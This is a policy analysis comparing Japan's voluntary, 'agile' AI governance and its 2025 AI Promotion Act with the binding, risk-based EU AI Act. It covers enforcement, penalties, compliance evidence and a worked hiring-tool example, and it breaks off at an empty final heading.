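# Japan's agile, non-binding approach to AI governance: its defenders, its critics and the comparison with the EU AI Act

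## What Japan and the EU ask of AI companies

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a binding law that bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for others and lets authorities fine companies that break the rules. Japan relies mainly on voluntary guidance. Since 2020 its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has promoted this approach as "agile governance", in which government, companies and citizens repeatedly set goals, act, evaluate the results and revise both the rules and the goals. Japan's 2025 AI law, the AI Promotion Act, contains no penalties. Critics object that nobody can enforce such rules and that nobody is accountable when an AI system causes harm.

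Soft law means guidelines, codes and standards that are not legally binding, while hard law means legally binding rules, usually backed by penalties. Japan and the EU use both. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute, so it is hard law in form, but it requires very little of companies. The EU also has voluntary codes of practice that help companies comply with the AI Act.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The Council of the EU's overview, *Artificial intelligence act*, describes four levels of risk. At the top are practices that the EU bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and, with limited exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. High-risk systems come next and include tools for recruitment, lending and medical diagnosis. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and image generators,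 people must be told when they are dealing with a machine or with machine-made content. Spam filters, video games and most other software fall into the lowest level, where the Act imposes no such duties.

Most of the Act's detailed rules concern high-risk systems, and most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Before the sale, it must assess whether the system meets these requirements and register it in an EU database. Afterwards, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties.

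*Risk levels*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the four levels apply only to AI systems. General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules. A company that offers such a model must document it, give the businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the danger that a very capable model could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model should not be classified this way. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Developers of models with systemic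 risk must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The maximum fines come in three bands, each a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

- €35 million or 7% for a banned practice;
- €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties;
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information.

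Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems.

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties. It can demand documents, require access to a model to evaluate it, and request that a company reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under *Article 101*, as reproduced by the European Commission, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules. The same ceiling applies to a provider that ignores a request for information or refuses access. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can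 cancel, lower or raise the fine.

The EU had planned to apply most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 as well. It changed course in July with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble gives the reason: the technical standards that companies need in order to prove compliance were late, and so were the national authorities. The law firm Cooley compares the old and new timetables in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The main changes are these:

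| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems classed by use, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
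| At least one national "sandbox" where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that generates sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |

The bans took effect on schedule in February 2025, as did the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025 and the disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes in August 2026.

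The Omnibus also changed some of the duties. Companies that once had to ensure their staff knew enough about AI must now take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery from the Act's direct high-risk regime to the EU's separate law on machines. But it gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office can inspect business premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover.

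### Japan's layers of guidance and law

Japan has introduced its AI rules gradually since 2019, and most of them are soft law. In March of that year, a government innovation council adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which set out values such as privacy, security, fair competition and transparency but give companies no procedure to follow.

METI then asked a group of experts how to put the principles into practice. In a July 2021 report, *AI Governance in Japan*, the group concluded that legally binding "horizontal" rules, which would cover AI in every sector, were unnecessary "at the moment", largely because it feared they would hold back innovation. The 2022 version of METI's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles instead sets out a procedure in which a company analyses the benefits and risks of its AI system, sets goals, builds an internal process to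 meet them, evaluates that process and then repeats the cycle.

In April 2024 METI and the communications ministry merged these guidelines with older ones into the AI Guidelines for Business. The merged guidelines offer practical advice and checklists for companies that develop AI, provide it to others or use it in their own work. The current version, 1.2, dates from 31 March 2026 and adds the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and of AI that controls physical machines. Like the first version, it is not legally binding.

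Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and all of it was in force by 1 September. According to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm network One Asia Lawyers Group, only one of the Act's 28 articles, Article 7, in substance sets rules of conduct for companies. The rest mostly concern the state, which must draw up a national AI plan and run an AI Strategy Headquarters made up of the whole cabinet under the prime minister.

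Article 7 covers any business that develops AI products, offers them or uses AI in its work. Such a business must endeavour to make active use of AI and must cooperate with national and local government measures. Lawyers disagree about how strong the duty to cooperate is. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), describes it as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", the weak form of obligation common in Japanese statutes. One Asia points out that the article uses "endeavour" only for the use of AI and "must" for cooperation. One Asia's reading is safer because FPF worked from a machine translation. Under either reading, the Act sets no penalty for a company that refuses to cooperate.

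Article 13 is an instruction to the government, which has to prepare guidelines that reflect international norms. The AI Strategy Headquarters adopted them on 19 December 2025. They are not binding either. They list ten considerations, from fairness and safety to innovation, and five things for companies to work on:

- oversight of AI that involves senior management;
- openness with users and others about how a system works and where its data came from;
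- safety, including ways to identify AI-generated content;
- plans for keeping services running after a failure;
- regard for the people and companies whose data an AI system uses.

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to an enforcement power. The government must follow developments in AI, analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. It then gives companies guidance, advice and information based on its findings, or takes "other necessary measures". One Asia stresses that the article uses "shall" rather than "may", which makes this a duty of the state. According to Japanese press reports cited by One Asia and FPF, the government might also publish the names of companies in serious cases, though the Act does not mention this. A lower house committee urged the government not to impose excessive burdens or disclosure demands when it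 investigates.

The Act requires the government to review how the law is working, and the national AI plan of July 2026 promised "constant" review of the AI rules, including the Act. That law may change soon, since a government panel outlined a bill on 27 November 2026 that would add penalties, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

Older statutes also apply to AI, and many carry penalties. The most general are the Act on the Protection of Personal Information and the Copyright Act. Laws on employment, medical devices, road traffic and finance cover AI in their own fields. A Japanese company can therefore break the law with an AI system, even though the AI Guidelines for Business are not legally binding.

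### A hiring tool in Munich and Osaka

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and it has one customer in Munich and another in Osaka.

Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers the Munich sale because it applies to providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. The tool is also plainly high-risk, since the European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example. The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor or preparatory tasks, but the Commission denies that exemption to a comparable recruitment system because its recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers.

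In December 2026 the seller must respect the bans, support its staff's knowledge of AI and, if applicants talk to a chatbot, make sure they know it is one. The EU's data protection law also already restricts fully automated decisions about people. The high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027. From then on, the seller must have risk management, bias checks, documentation and provisions for human oversight in place before it puts a new tool on the market. It assesses the tool itself, because hiring systems need no outside approval, and then registers it.

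A company that puts its system on the market early may avoid much of this. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the high-risk rules apply to a system on the market before that date only if its design later changes significantly. Having one unit on the market before then is enough to qualify for the exemption, and the company can keep selling units of the same type and model. If the Munich employer were a public authority, the exemption would end in August 2030, but a private employer could keep using an unchanged tool indefinitely.

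Once the duties apply, a German market surveillance authority can ask for the documentation and investigate. The AI Office takes its place if the seller, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model inside the tool. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the surveillance authority under Article 85 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*). A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision. A seller that does nothing risks an order to correct or withdraw the product and a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

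In Osaka, the tool's purpose makes no difference under the AI Promotion Act, because the Act has no risk categories. The seller does not have to register, assess or document the tool. The voluntary AI Guidelines for Business advise the seller to look for bias in the data and the model and to leave room for human judgement, and the December 2025 guidelines, also voluntary, add management oversight and openness with users. The seller's one firm duty under the Act is to cooperate with government measures, for instance by answering a survey. The Act has no express clause on foreign companies, but the minister responsible told parliament in April 2025 that it covers those that do business with people in Japan.

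If applicants complained that the tool marked down women, the government could study the case under Article 16 and give the seller guidance or advice. A seller that ignored the advice would face no fine under the Act, though the government might publish its name. Other laws would matter more. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act forbids sex discrimination in hiring, but that duty falls on the employer in Osaka, not on the company that sold it the software. Both must follow the Act on the Protection of Personal Information when they handle applicants' data. The commission that enforces that law can demand reports, inspect premises and issue orders, and a company that disobeys an order commits an offence.

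## The case for agile governance

Japan's case for non-binding AI governance goes back to a study group that METI set up in 2019. The group of academics, lawyers and executives published three reports, in 2020, 2021 and 2022, on how to govern a society that depends on software. The reports cover driverless cars, drones, online platforms and payment systems as well as AI.

### How METI's model works

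In the first report, METI (2020) argued that ordinary regulation suits a world that changes slowly, where people make the decisions and business mostly stays within national borders. In such a world, legislators can tell companies what to do, inspectors can check on them from time to time, and courts can find the person at fault. METI thought digital technology undermines each step, because products change before legislators can revise the rules, companies know far more about their systems than inspectors do, and it is often unclear who should be held responsible for a decision that software has made. METI therefore wanted the law to state the results companies must achieve and leave the methods to them, with voluntary standards to help them choose.

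In its 2021 report, METI named the model "agile governance" and described it as a cycle. A company that sells a hiring tool might go through it like this:

1. It analyses the conditions and risks, including who the tool could harm and which laws apply.
2. It sets goals, for example that men and women with similar qualifications should receive similar rankings.
3. It designs a system to meet the goals. This covers technology, rules and organisation, so it might include bias tests, contract terms for employers and a team that handles complaints.
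4. It runs the system, monitors it, and tells the people affected about the goals, the risks and the results.
5. It evaluates the results. If the tool still marks down women, the company changes the design and tries again.
6. It checks whether conditions have changed, perhaps because of a new law or a new use of the tool, and revises the goals if necessary.

Steps 3 to 5 are close to the "plan, do, check, act" routine that many companies already use to manage quality, as METI acknowledged in its 2022 report. The new element is step 6, which allows the goals themselves to be revised. The government is supposed to apply the same cycle to its own laws and guidelines.

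Agile governance also requires deciding which problems to leave to companies and which to settle by law, which METI calls "governance of governance". In its example, the law sets the level of the goals, companies choose how to reach them, customers and communities judge the results, and public and private bodies build shared infrastructure together. METI accepts that detailed rules may still be right where an accident would be catastrophic, as in a nuclear power plant.

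Companies also have to explain more under this model than under "comply or explain", the rule in Japan's corporate governance code that lets a company depart from the code if it states its reasons. METI found that many companies complied only as a formality. It prefers "comply and explain", under which a company has to show how it meets a goal even when it complies.

### Penalties and compensation in the three reports

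METI's group wanted to treat companies much more strictly than Japan's AI policy later did. In 2020 it wrote that penalties must be strong enough to make compliance worthwhile and should reflect the harm to society. It suggested that the government name offenders publicly and bar them from public contracts. It also recommended that Japan consider deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors hold back criminal charges if a company cooperates with an investigation and fixes the problem.

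The 2021 proposals went further and included fines based on a company's turnover, the loss of required certificates after a conviction and, in some fields, rewards for whistleblowers. A company that found its own violation, reported it, cooperated and took steps to prevent another would receive a much smaller penalty or none.

The group also proposed strict liability, which means that a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was not at fault. Its reasoning was that an AI system will fail at some rate however careful the developer is. Under strict liability the developer can estimate the cost of those failures and include it in the price, and victims do not have to prove negligence. But the group feared that a rule without exceptions would deter companies from products whose dangers nobody can foresee. It therefore separated risks, whose likelihood a company can calculate,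 from uncertainties, whose likelihood it cannot. The 2022 report sets out what would happen after an accident:

- If the company could have foreseen the risk, it hands over information and pays compensation.
- If it could not, it hands over information, cooperates with investigators and promises improvements, and prosecutors defer the case.
- If it refuses to cooperate or breaks its promises, it faces heavy fines and can lose its certification.

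Insurance or a public fund would help victims when the company did not pay. The group admitted that the line between risk and uncertainty would be hard to draw at first, and that companies might exploit this. The AI Promotion Act contains none of these measures.

### Agile rules can be binding

"Agile" describes how readily people revise the rules, so binding rules can be agile too, though descriptions of Japan's approach often conflate the word with "non-binding", "sector-specific" and "light". METI's example is a Japanese law on digital platforms that took effect in 2021. It requires the largest platforms to disclose their trading terms and report on their own conduct. METI reviews the reports, hears from consumers and business partners, and publishes its assessment. The government uses this assessment when it revises its ordinances and guidelines.

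The 2021 group conceded that guidelines, although easier to revise than laws, offer "no fundamental solution" to the problem of keeping up with technology. It added that guidelines can hinder innovation as much as regulations do if companies feel bound by them.

The group also argued against regulating sector by sector. Because digital services cut across industries, it wanted rules based on a system's function and risks. Japan's AI policy instead relies largely on separate laws for areas such as employment, finance and medicine. The EU AI Act applies one set of requirements to hiring, credit and education, so in this respect it is closer to METI's reports than Japan's own policy is.

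The turnover-based fines and strict liability in METI's model are not "light". Japan adopted the model's voluntary guidance and regular revision but left out the sanctions, which were meant to give companies a reason to take part. The three reports therefore give little support to a law without penalties.

### The World Economic Forum's part

The term "agile governance" is older than METI's reports. The World Economic Forum published a white paper titled *Agile Governance* in April 2018. Forum staff later quoted the paper's definition in Mergenthaler, Landale and Guthrie's chapter of *Changing Mindsets to Realize the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development*. The definition begins with an aim few governments would say they oppose: "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policy-making".

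In the same year the Forum, METI and the Asia Pacific Initiative, a Tokyo think tank, founded the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan. The centre and METI worked closely together. Chizuru Suga, who headed the centre, was an observer on the study group for the 2020 report. By January 2022 she was director of the METI division that ran the group, and the centre's new head had replaced her as observer. METI also held a workshop on "governance innovation" at the centre in February 2020, according to the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *I&J and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry Organize Workshop* (2020).

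METI and the Forum shared people, premises and vocabulary, which makes influence likely but does not establish that METI took its model from the Forum. METI itself compares its cycle to older management routines and to an international standard on information security.

The evidence that Japan influenced others is weaker. METI wrote in 2022 that its reports had "attracted attention from the global community". Slides on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications support this with compliments from abroad, including one from a person who used to handle agile governance at the Forum. Agile Nations, a network that Japan and six other countries founded in November 2020 with the Forum's help, is firmer evidence. Its members agreed to cooperate on rules for new technology, which shows that governments liked the idea of agile governance but not that it works.

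*Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), the Forum's toolkit for regulators, openly acknowledges this gap. It describes seven approaches, including forecasting, supervised experiments, rules that specify outcomes, and self-regulation by industry, and calls on governments to replace "regulate-and-forget" with "adapt-and-learn". But it says that it is not a guide to good practice, because in many cases there was too little evidence of the techniques' effects to recommend them. By January 2026, in *Global leadership, local action* (2026), the Forum was presenting Japan's path as one other countries could learn from. The Forum co-founded the Tokyo centre, so it is not an independent judge.

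### Hiroki Habuka's defence

Much of the English-language case for Japan's approach comes from one of its designers, Hiroki Habuka. He led the 2020 project as a METI official and was the 2022 report's lead author. He has since written about Japanese policy for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

In *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7* (CSIS, February 2023), Habuka distinguished "regulation on AI", which manages AI's risks, from "regulation for AI", which changes old laws so that people can use AI. Japan relied mainly on guidance to manage the risks, but it was passing binding laws to enable AI's use. It had legalised some automated driving on public roads, allowed certain credit card companies to set credit limits with AI instead of a statutory formula, and let plants with advanced safety technology run for up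 to eight years without stopping for inspections.

Habuka divided the G7 countries into two groups. France, Germany, Italy and Canada were choosing comprehensive binding rules, while Japan, the United Kingdom and, for the time being, the United States preferred guidance and sector-specific laws. He argued that the two groups asked for much the same things, apart from legal force. Both wanted companies to inform the people affected, assess the impact of their systems and keep records, at least for some high-risk uses.

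This understates the difference, though it was a reasonable reading of the drafts in early 2023. The EU bans some uses of AI, and Japan's guidance has no equivalent. Habuka himself drew a sharper contrast in *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* in October 2025, writing that an EU authority can act because a company failed to follow a required process, whereas Japan acts only if a harmful outcome has occurred. He also noted that the EU, unlike Japan, places special duties on AI that evaluates people, such as hiring tools. He attributed this to culture, suggesting that Japanese people are more comfortable with AI as something like an equal. This explanation is circular, because his evidence for the cultural difference is the difference between the laws.

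Japan changed course between these two papers. In the first half of 2024, papers from the governing Liberal Democratic Party and the government's AI strategy team recommended binding rules for the largest AI models. A government study group dropped the idea in an interim report of February 2025. Habuka gave several reasons in *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, published by CSIS that month: AI risks were complex and hard to test for, the new Trump administration was deregulating, and the governing party had lost its majority. Politics therefore influenced the revision at least as much as the kind of evaluation that METI's cycle calls for. Habuka supported the outcome, but he criticised the study group for meeting behind closed doors and called for an open process with a wider range of participants. METI's own group was also fairly narrow, with a 2022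 membership list that includes an Airbnb lawyer and several technology executives but no consumer organisation or trade union.

By October 2025, Habuka was describing the AI Promotion Act itself as an agile cycle in which the government makes a national plan, studies harm and revises policy.

Habuka also saw a role for Japan as a go-between among countries with different rules. His 2023 paper proposed that countries first share reports of incidents and good practice, then agree on technical standards, and finally achieve interoperability by accepting one another's certificates and assessments. His main example of success is the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched as chair of the G7 in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct and eleven principles for developers of advanced AI. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* explains that the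 principles leave room for national differences. Companies can now report on their practices through a framework run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These agreements do not reach Habuka's third step. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, a company that fully follows Japan's AI Guidelines for Business will still have to carry out the AI Act's assessment before it can put a new hiring tool on the EU market.

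### Four premises

Taken together, the arguments of METI, the Forum and Habuka rest on four premises:

1. AI changes faster than legislators can revise detailed rules.
2. Detailed rules stifle innovation.
3. Existing laws already cover the main risks.
4. Companies will govern themselves if the government gives them guidance and the market punishes bad conduct.

Habuka himself has qualified the last two points. He wrote in 2023 that negligence is hard to establish when an AI system causes harm, and in 2025 that start-ups often lack the resources for safety work.

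### Does AI outpace detailed rules?

Noriyuki Yanagawa, the economist who chaired METI's group, gave a reason for this worry that is partly specific to Japan. In his preface to the 2020 report, he wrote that Japan is slow to revise its laws, possibly because lawmakers are so anxious to avoid mistakes. A country that is slow to revise its laws has more reason than most to keep details out of them.

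The EU tried to solve the problem within a binding law. The AI Act states many requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to European standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Developers of general-purpose models can use a code of practice in a similar way. The Commission can also change parts of the Act through "delegated acts", which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Under Article 7 it can add uses to the high-risk list, and under Article 51 it can adjust the computing threshold for models with systemic risk.

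The Commission can add a new high-risk use only within areas that the Act already lists, such as employment or education. Adding a new area or a new ban requires legislation.

Defenders of Japan's approach can also point out that the EU needed a new law, the Digital Omnibus, to postpone duties whose technical standards were late. This is a fair criticism of the timetable, but the standards were the flexible part of the system, meant to keep pace with technology. METI's model also puts goals in the law and methods in standards, so late standards would leave companies just as unsure how to comply.

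The AI Guidelines for Business and the EU AI Act both date from 2024 and both changed in 2026, so the revisions differ more in content than in speed. Japan used its latest revision to add advice on AI agents, while the EU used much of its own to fix the Act's schedule. So legislators do struggle to keep detailed rules current, but that is a reason to put the details somewhere easier to change, not to do without binding duties or penalties.

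### Do detailed rules stifle innovation?

The EU's detailed rules for makers of hiring or credit tools do not apply yet, so nobody can measure how they affect those companies. But some companies may already have changed their plans in anticipation. A fair test would follow similar companies in Japan and the EU once the rules apply.

Japan's record offers some indirect evidence. The country ranked only twelfth in the world for private AI investment in Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, according to a Cabinet Office summary cited by FPF. Japan had no general AI law at the time, so strict AI rules cannot explain the low ranking, though such rules might have pushed investment lower still.

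METI and Habuka both give examples in which businesses needed clearer rules. According to METI's 2022 report, renting out spare rooms had an uncertain legal status in Japan until a 2018 law expressly allowed it. Habuka's example is the government's campaign against "analog" regulations, which required people to carry out inspections or be present on site. By the end of May 2025, officials had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 provisions on their list. Companies may now use AI for many of these tasks, but the reforms do not specify which systems are good enough or who is liable if one fails. Habuka expects companies to hold back until those questions have answers.

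The most direct evidence on Japan's results comes from Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo, who reviewed the policy in the journal *Risk Sciences* in October 2026. KeAi Publishing, the publisher, summarises their findings in *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*. After parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, personal use of generative AI rose sharply, and trial use within companies came close to international levels. But the gap in deployment between large and smaller companies did not narrow, and companies still rated their own digital transformation near the bottom of the scale.

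Wang argues that promotion makes it cheaper to try AI but does not supply the money, technical staff or management authority that a company needs to replace old systems and reorganise its work. Smaller companies lack these resources. If he is right, lighter rules will not help them much, because regulation was not their main obstacle. The rise in trial use is also weak evidence for Japan's approach, since generative AI spread quickly in countries with very different laws.

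Wang and Yokoyama see Japan's problem as too little use of AI rather than too much risk from it. In their surveys, Japanese respondents were among the best at answering objective questions about AI and the least confident that they understood it. Low public trust, ageing computer systems and a shortage of workers made the failure to use AI seem more urgent to the government. Its second national AI plan, of July 2026, therefore turns to how organisations make decisions and arrange their work.

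The two researchers also warn that voluntary compliance protects poorly against rare, severe events, and that a law designed to promote AI may make it harder to add regulation later. The government can make some adjustments through its yearly revision of the national plan without amending the Act, but the plan cannot create penalties.

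## Whether companies follow rules that carry no penalty

A rule is legally enforceable if an authority or a court can make a company obey it, or punish the company for refusing. It is enforceable in practice if companies change what they do because of it. Japan's AI guidelines are deliberately not legally enforceable. The Cabinet Office's outline of the December 2025 guidelines, *ＡＩ法に基づく指針骨子（案）の概要*, describes them as a way to encourage companies and citizens to act voluntarily. Defenders of Japan's approach argue that such guidance is enforceable in practice.

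It is difficult to check whether companies follow rules because of the rules themselves when there is no penalty for ignoring them. A company in Osaka that sells a hiring tool might look for bias in its data, as the AI Guidelines for Business advise, but it might have done so without them. A change in a company's practice is evidence that the guidelines work only if they caused it, directly or through a customer's demands.

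### How guidance is supposed to work

Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University makes the defenders' argument in a commentary for the National Bureau of Asian Research. Ministries invite leading companies onto the commissions that draft guidelines, which implicitly commits those companies to the result. Ministries can then steer companies through administrative guidance, which consists of non-binding requests and advice. Yoshinaga argues that companies tend to comply because refusal could damage their reputation, lose them government support or bring stricter regulation later. She thinks they fear reputational harm far more than legal penalties.

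Her evidence is that many technology companies already followed the predecessors of the AI Guidelines for Business, but she gives no figures. Another possible explanation is that companies on a drafting commission write down what they already do, and so comply without changing anything.

Japanese law limits how much officials can pressure companies to follow their advice. Article 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act makes administrative guidance depend on voluntary cooperation and forbids officials from treating anyone unfavorably for not following it. The Act defines administrative guidance as a request to a specific person or company, so this protection covers a ministry's advice to one seller more clearly than guidelines published for everyone. Officials who withdrew the Osaka company's subsidy because it had rejected their advice would break this rule. The fear of losing government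 support could still make companies comply, even where withdrawing it would be unlawful, because a company that depends on a ministry's goodwill may not want to assert its rights.

The state can more easily require compliance when it spends its own money. In May 2025 the Digital Agency issued a guideline on how ministries buy and use generative AI, which applies the principles of the AI Guidelines for Business to public procurement and contracts. The law firm Baker McKenzie also points to the agriculture ministry's non-binding guidelines on contracts for AI and data, which are meant to protect farmers' know-how. When farmers or cooperatives use government subsidies to adopt smart farming equipment, the service contracts must comply with those guidelines. The firm's lawyers suggest "semi-hard law" may be a better name for such rules and warn businesses not to take the term "soft law" at face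 value.

In the farming example, the subsidy and the contract make the guidelines binding. A company that takes no public money and sells only to private customers doesn't have to follow them unless those customers write them into their own contracts. The employer in Osaka has no duty to do this, but if it did, it could sue the seller for breach of contract.

Courts could also give the AI guidelines legal weight. A judge deciding whether a company had been negligent might treat them as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Neither Yoshinaga nor Baker McKenzie cites a judgment that used the guidelines this way, so this remains a possibility. It would also help only after someone had suffered harm and sued.

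### Legal force in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, compared how much of the world's AI guidance is binding. They chose places that have influence over AI but no developer of the most advanced models, including Japan, Korea, Brazil, the United Kingdom and the EU. Five researchers searched laws, guidelines, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026 for provisions on general-purpose AI. They looked at four subjects:

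- assessing large-scale risks;
- evaluating models and checking claims about them;
- prohibiting uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

The researchers also recorded it as a finding when a completed search turned up nothing on a subject. Outside experts checked the findings, by interview for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the rest.

The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 (22%) were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of those. Half the jurisdictions, including Japan, had no binding provisions of their own. Japan nonetheless had 25 non-binding provisions and was one of only five jurisdictions with more than one provision on every subject.

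Schwab and colleagues count no hard law in Japan, although the country has an AI statute, the AI Promotion Act. They do not mention the Act when they discuss Japan's lack of hard law. They may have left it out of the count because they looked mainly for documents that define general-purpose AI or address risks specific to it, and the Act deals with AI in general.

Schwab and colleagues also say that in Japan a rule's legal form is a poor guide to its force. Their example is the 2026 version of the government's procurement guideline. Suppliers have to work through check sheets that call for testing and a formal assessment, with one check before release and another after any major update to the model. They classed the guideline's provisions as requirements, although it creates no duty that a court could enforce. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean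 "obey". The expert's model case was the screening of telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds, in which the government's guidance did not name its target but the industry understood who the target was.

This is one anonymous person's account, and the example comes from national security rather than AI. It cannot show how many companies obey, or whether they would follow advice about bias in a hiring tool as readily as a warning about a security threat. The rest of the study cannot settle this either. The researchers acknowledge that they recorded what documents require and did not observe what companies do.

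Two of their foreign cases help to explain when guidance works. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued non-binding guidance on AI, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. In Chile, according to another expert, companies at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation to be open about AI, but chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. The Emirati case resembles Japanese procurement because the body issuing the guidance already had power over the companies. The Chilean case is better evidence for soft law, though it too rests on a single account. METI does not license AI developers, so outside procurement and subsidies its guidance has to work more like the Chilean recommendation.

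### Companies that did not cooperate

In November 2026 the Japanese government provided evidence against the defenders. A Cabinet Office working group was reviewing the AI Promotion Act, which allows the state only to make inquiries and give guidance and advice, as the news site 日本時事新聞 explained in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). On 18 November the group circulated an outline of its conclusions. According to 日本時事新聞, the outline recorded that some companies had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16. It did not identify the companies or the inquiries.

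The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), which summarises the Act, states that businesses must cooperate with government measures. If an inquiry counts as such a measure, these companies appear to have disregarded the one firm duty that the Act places on them, and they faced no penalty.

A company that refuses to cooperate also stops the Article 16 process at its first step, because the government cannot give useful advice about a system the company will not describe.

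The government had expected to rely on this procedure. In May 2025 Toshiko Takeya, a member of parliament, asked whether the bill would help prevent sexual images made with generative AI. According to the parliamentary record quoted by the website 国会まるごとナビ, the responsible minister, Minoru Kiuchi, replied that the government expected to use Article 16 inquiries, guidance and advice where existing law could not easily deal with a threat to people's rights. A company's refusal to cooperate does the most damage in these cases, because the government has little other law to fall back on.

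The outline gives no compliance rate. If the government approached hundreds of companies and two refused, defenders could fairly call the system a success on average. But an average is a poor measure when the danger comes from a few very capable models, because one developer's failure to respond may matter more than answers from a hundred ordinary companies. The working group concluded that the government needs the power to demand information, backed by penalties.

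According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic's Japanese company told the working group on 11 November that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient" and that it supported clear rules and government oversight for the most advanced models. Anthropic has an interest in such rules because they would also bind its competitors.

### The code on training data

Japan's 2026 code on generative AI and intellectual property is a hard test for voluntary rules, because it calls for information that companies have commercial and legal reasons to withhold. Under the code, AI providers should disclose how they train their models, what types of data they use and how they collect it, as Amber V reported in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (2026). If a copyright holder or user asks, and certain conditions are met, the provider should also disclose whether its training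 data includes particular works. Companies need not reveal trade secrets or sensitive safety information. The code works by "comply or explain", so a company may decline a request if it gives its reasons.

In January 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, an industry group, objected to the draft code in *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）に対する提出意見案* (2026). It asked which article of the AI Promotion Act the code rested on, and wanted companies to be able to use their existing corporate reports instead of a new format. It also complained that the draft set no clear standard for an acceptable explanation, and asked for good examples. Critics of soft law should share the concern about standards, because without one a company can give almost any reason and still follow the code.

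Five companies filed on 26 October, the first day the government accepted filings, according to *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026). They included Google and two Japanese companies, SB Intuitions and ABEJA. Google and ABEJA said they would not answer rights holders' queries about individual web addresses. The office that receives the filings does not review them, but anyone can read them.

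One day's filings are little evidence of how many companies will eventually respond, but they show that a voluntary code can produce some public disclosure, even from a large foreign company. Google and ABEJA have both followed the code, but an illustrator still cannot use it to find out from them whether a model was trained on her website.

The draft code drew on corporate governance, where investors who dislike a company's explanation can sell their shares. The illustrator has no comparable way to put pressure on an AI developer. She can complain publicly or sue for copyright infringement, but a lawsuit may require information the company has declined to give.

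### Pressure on foreign developers

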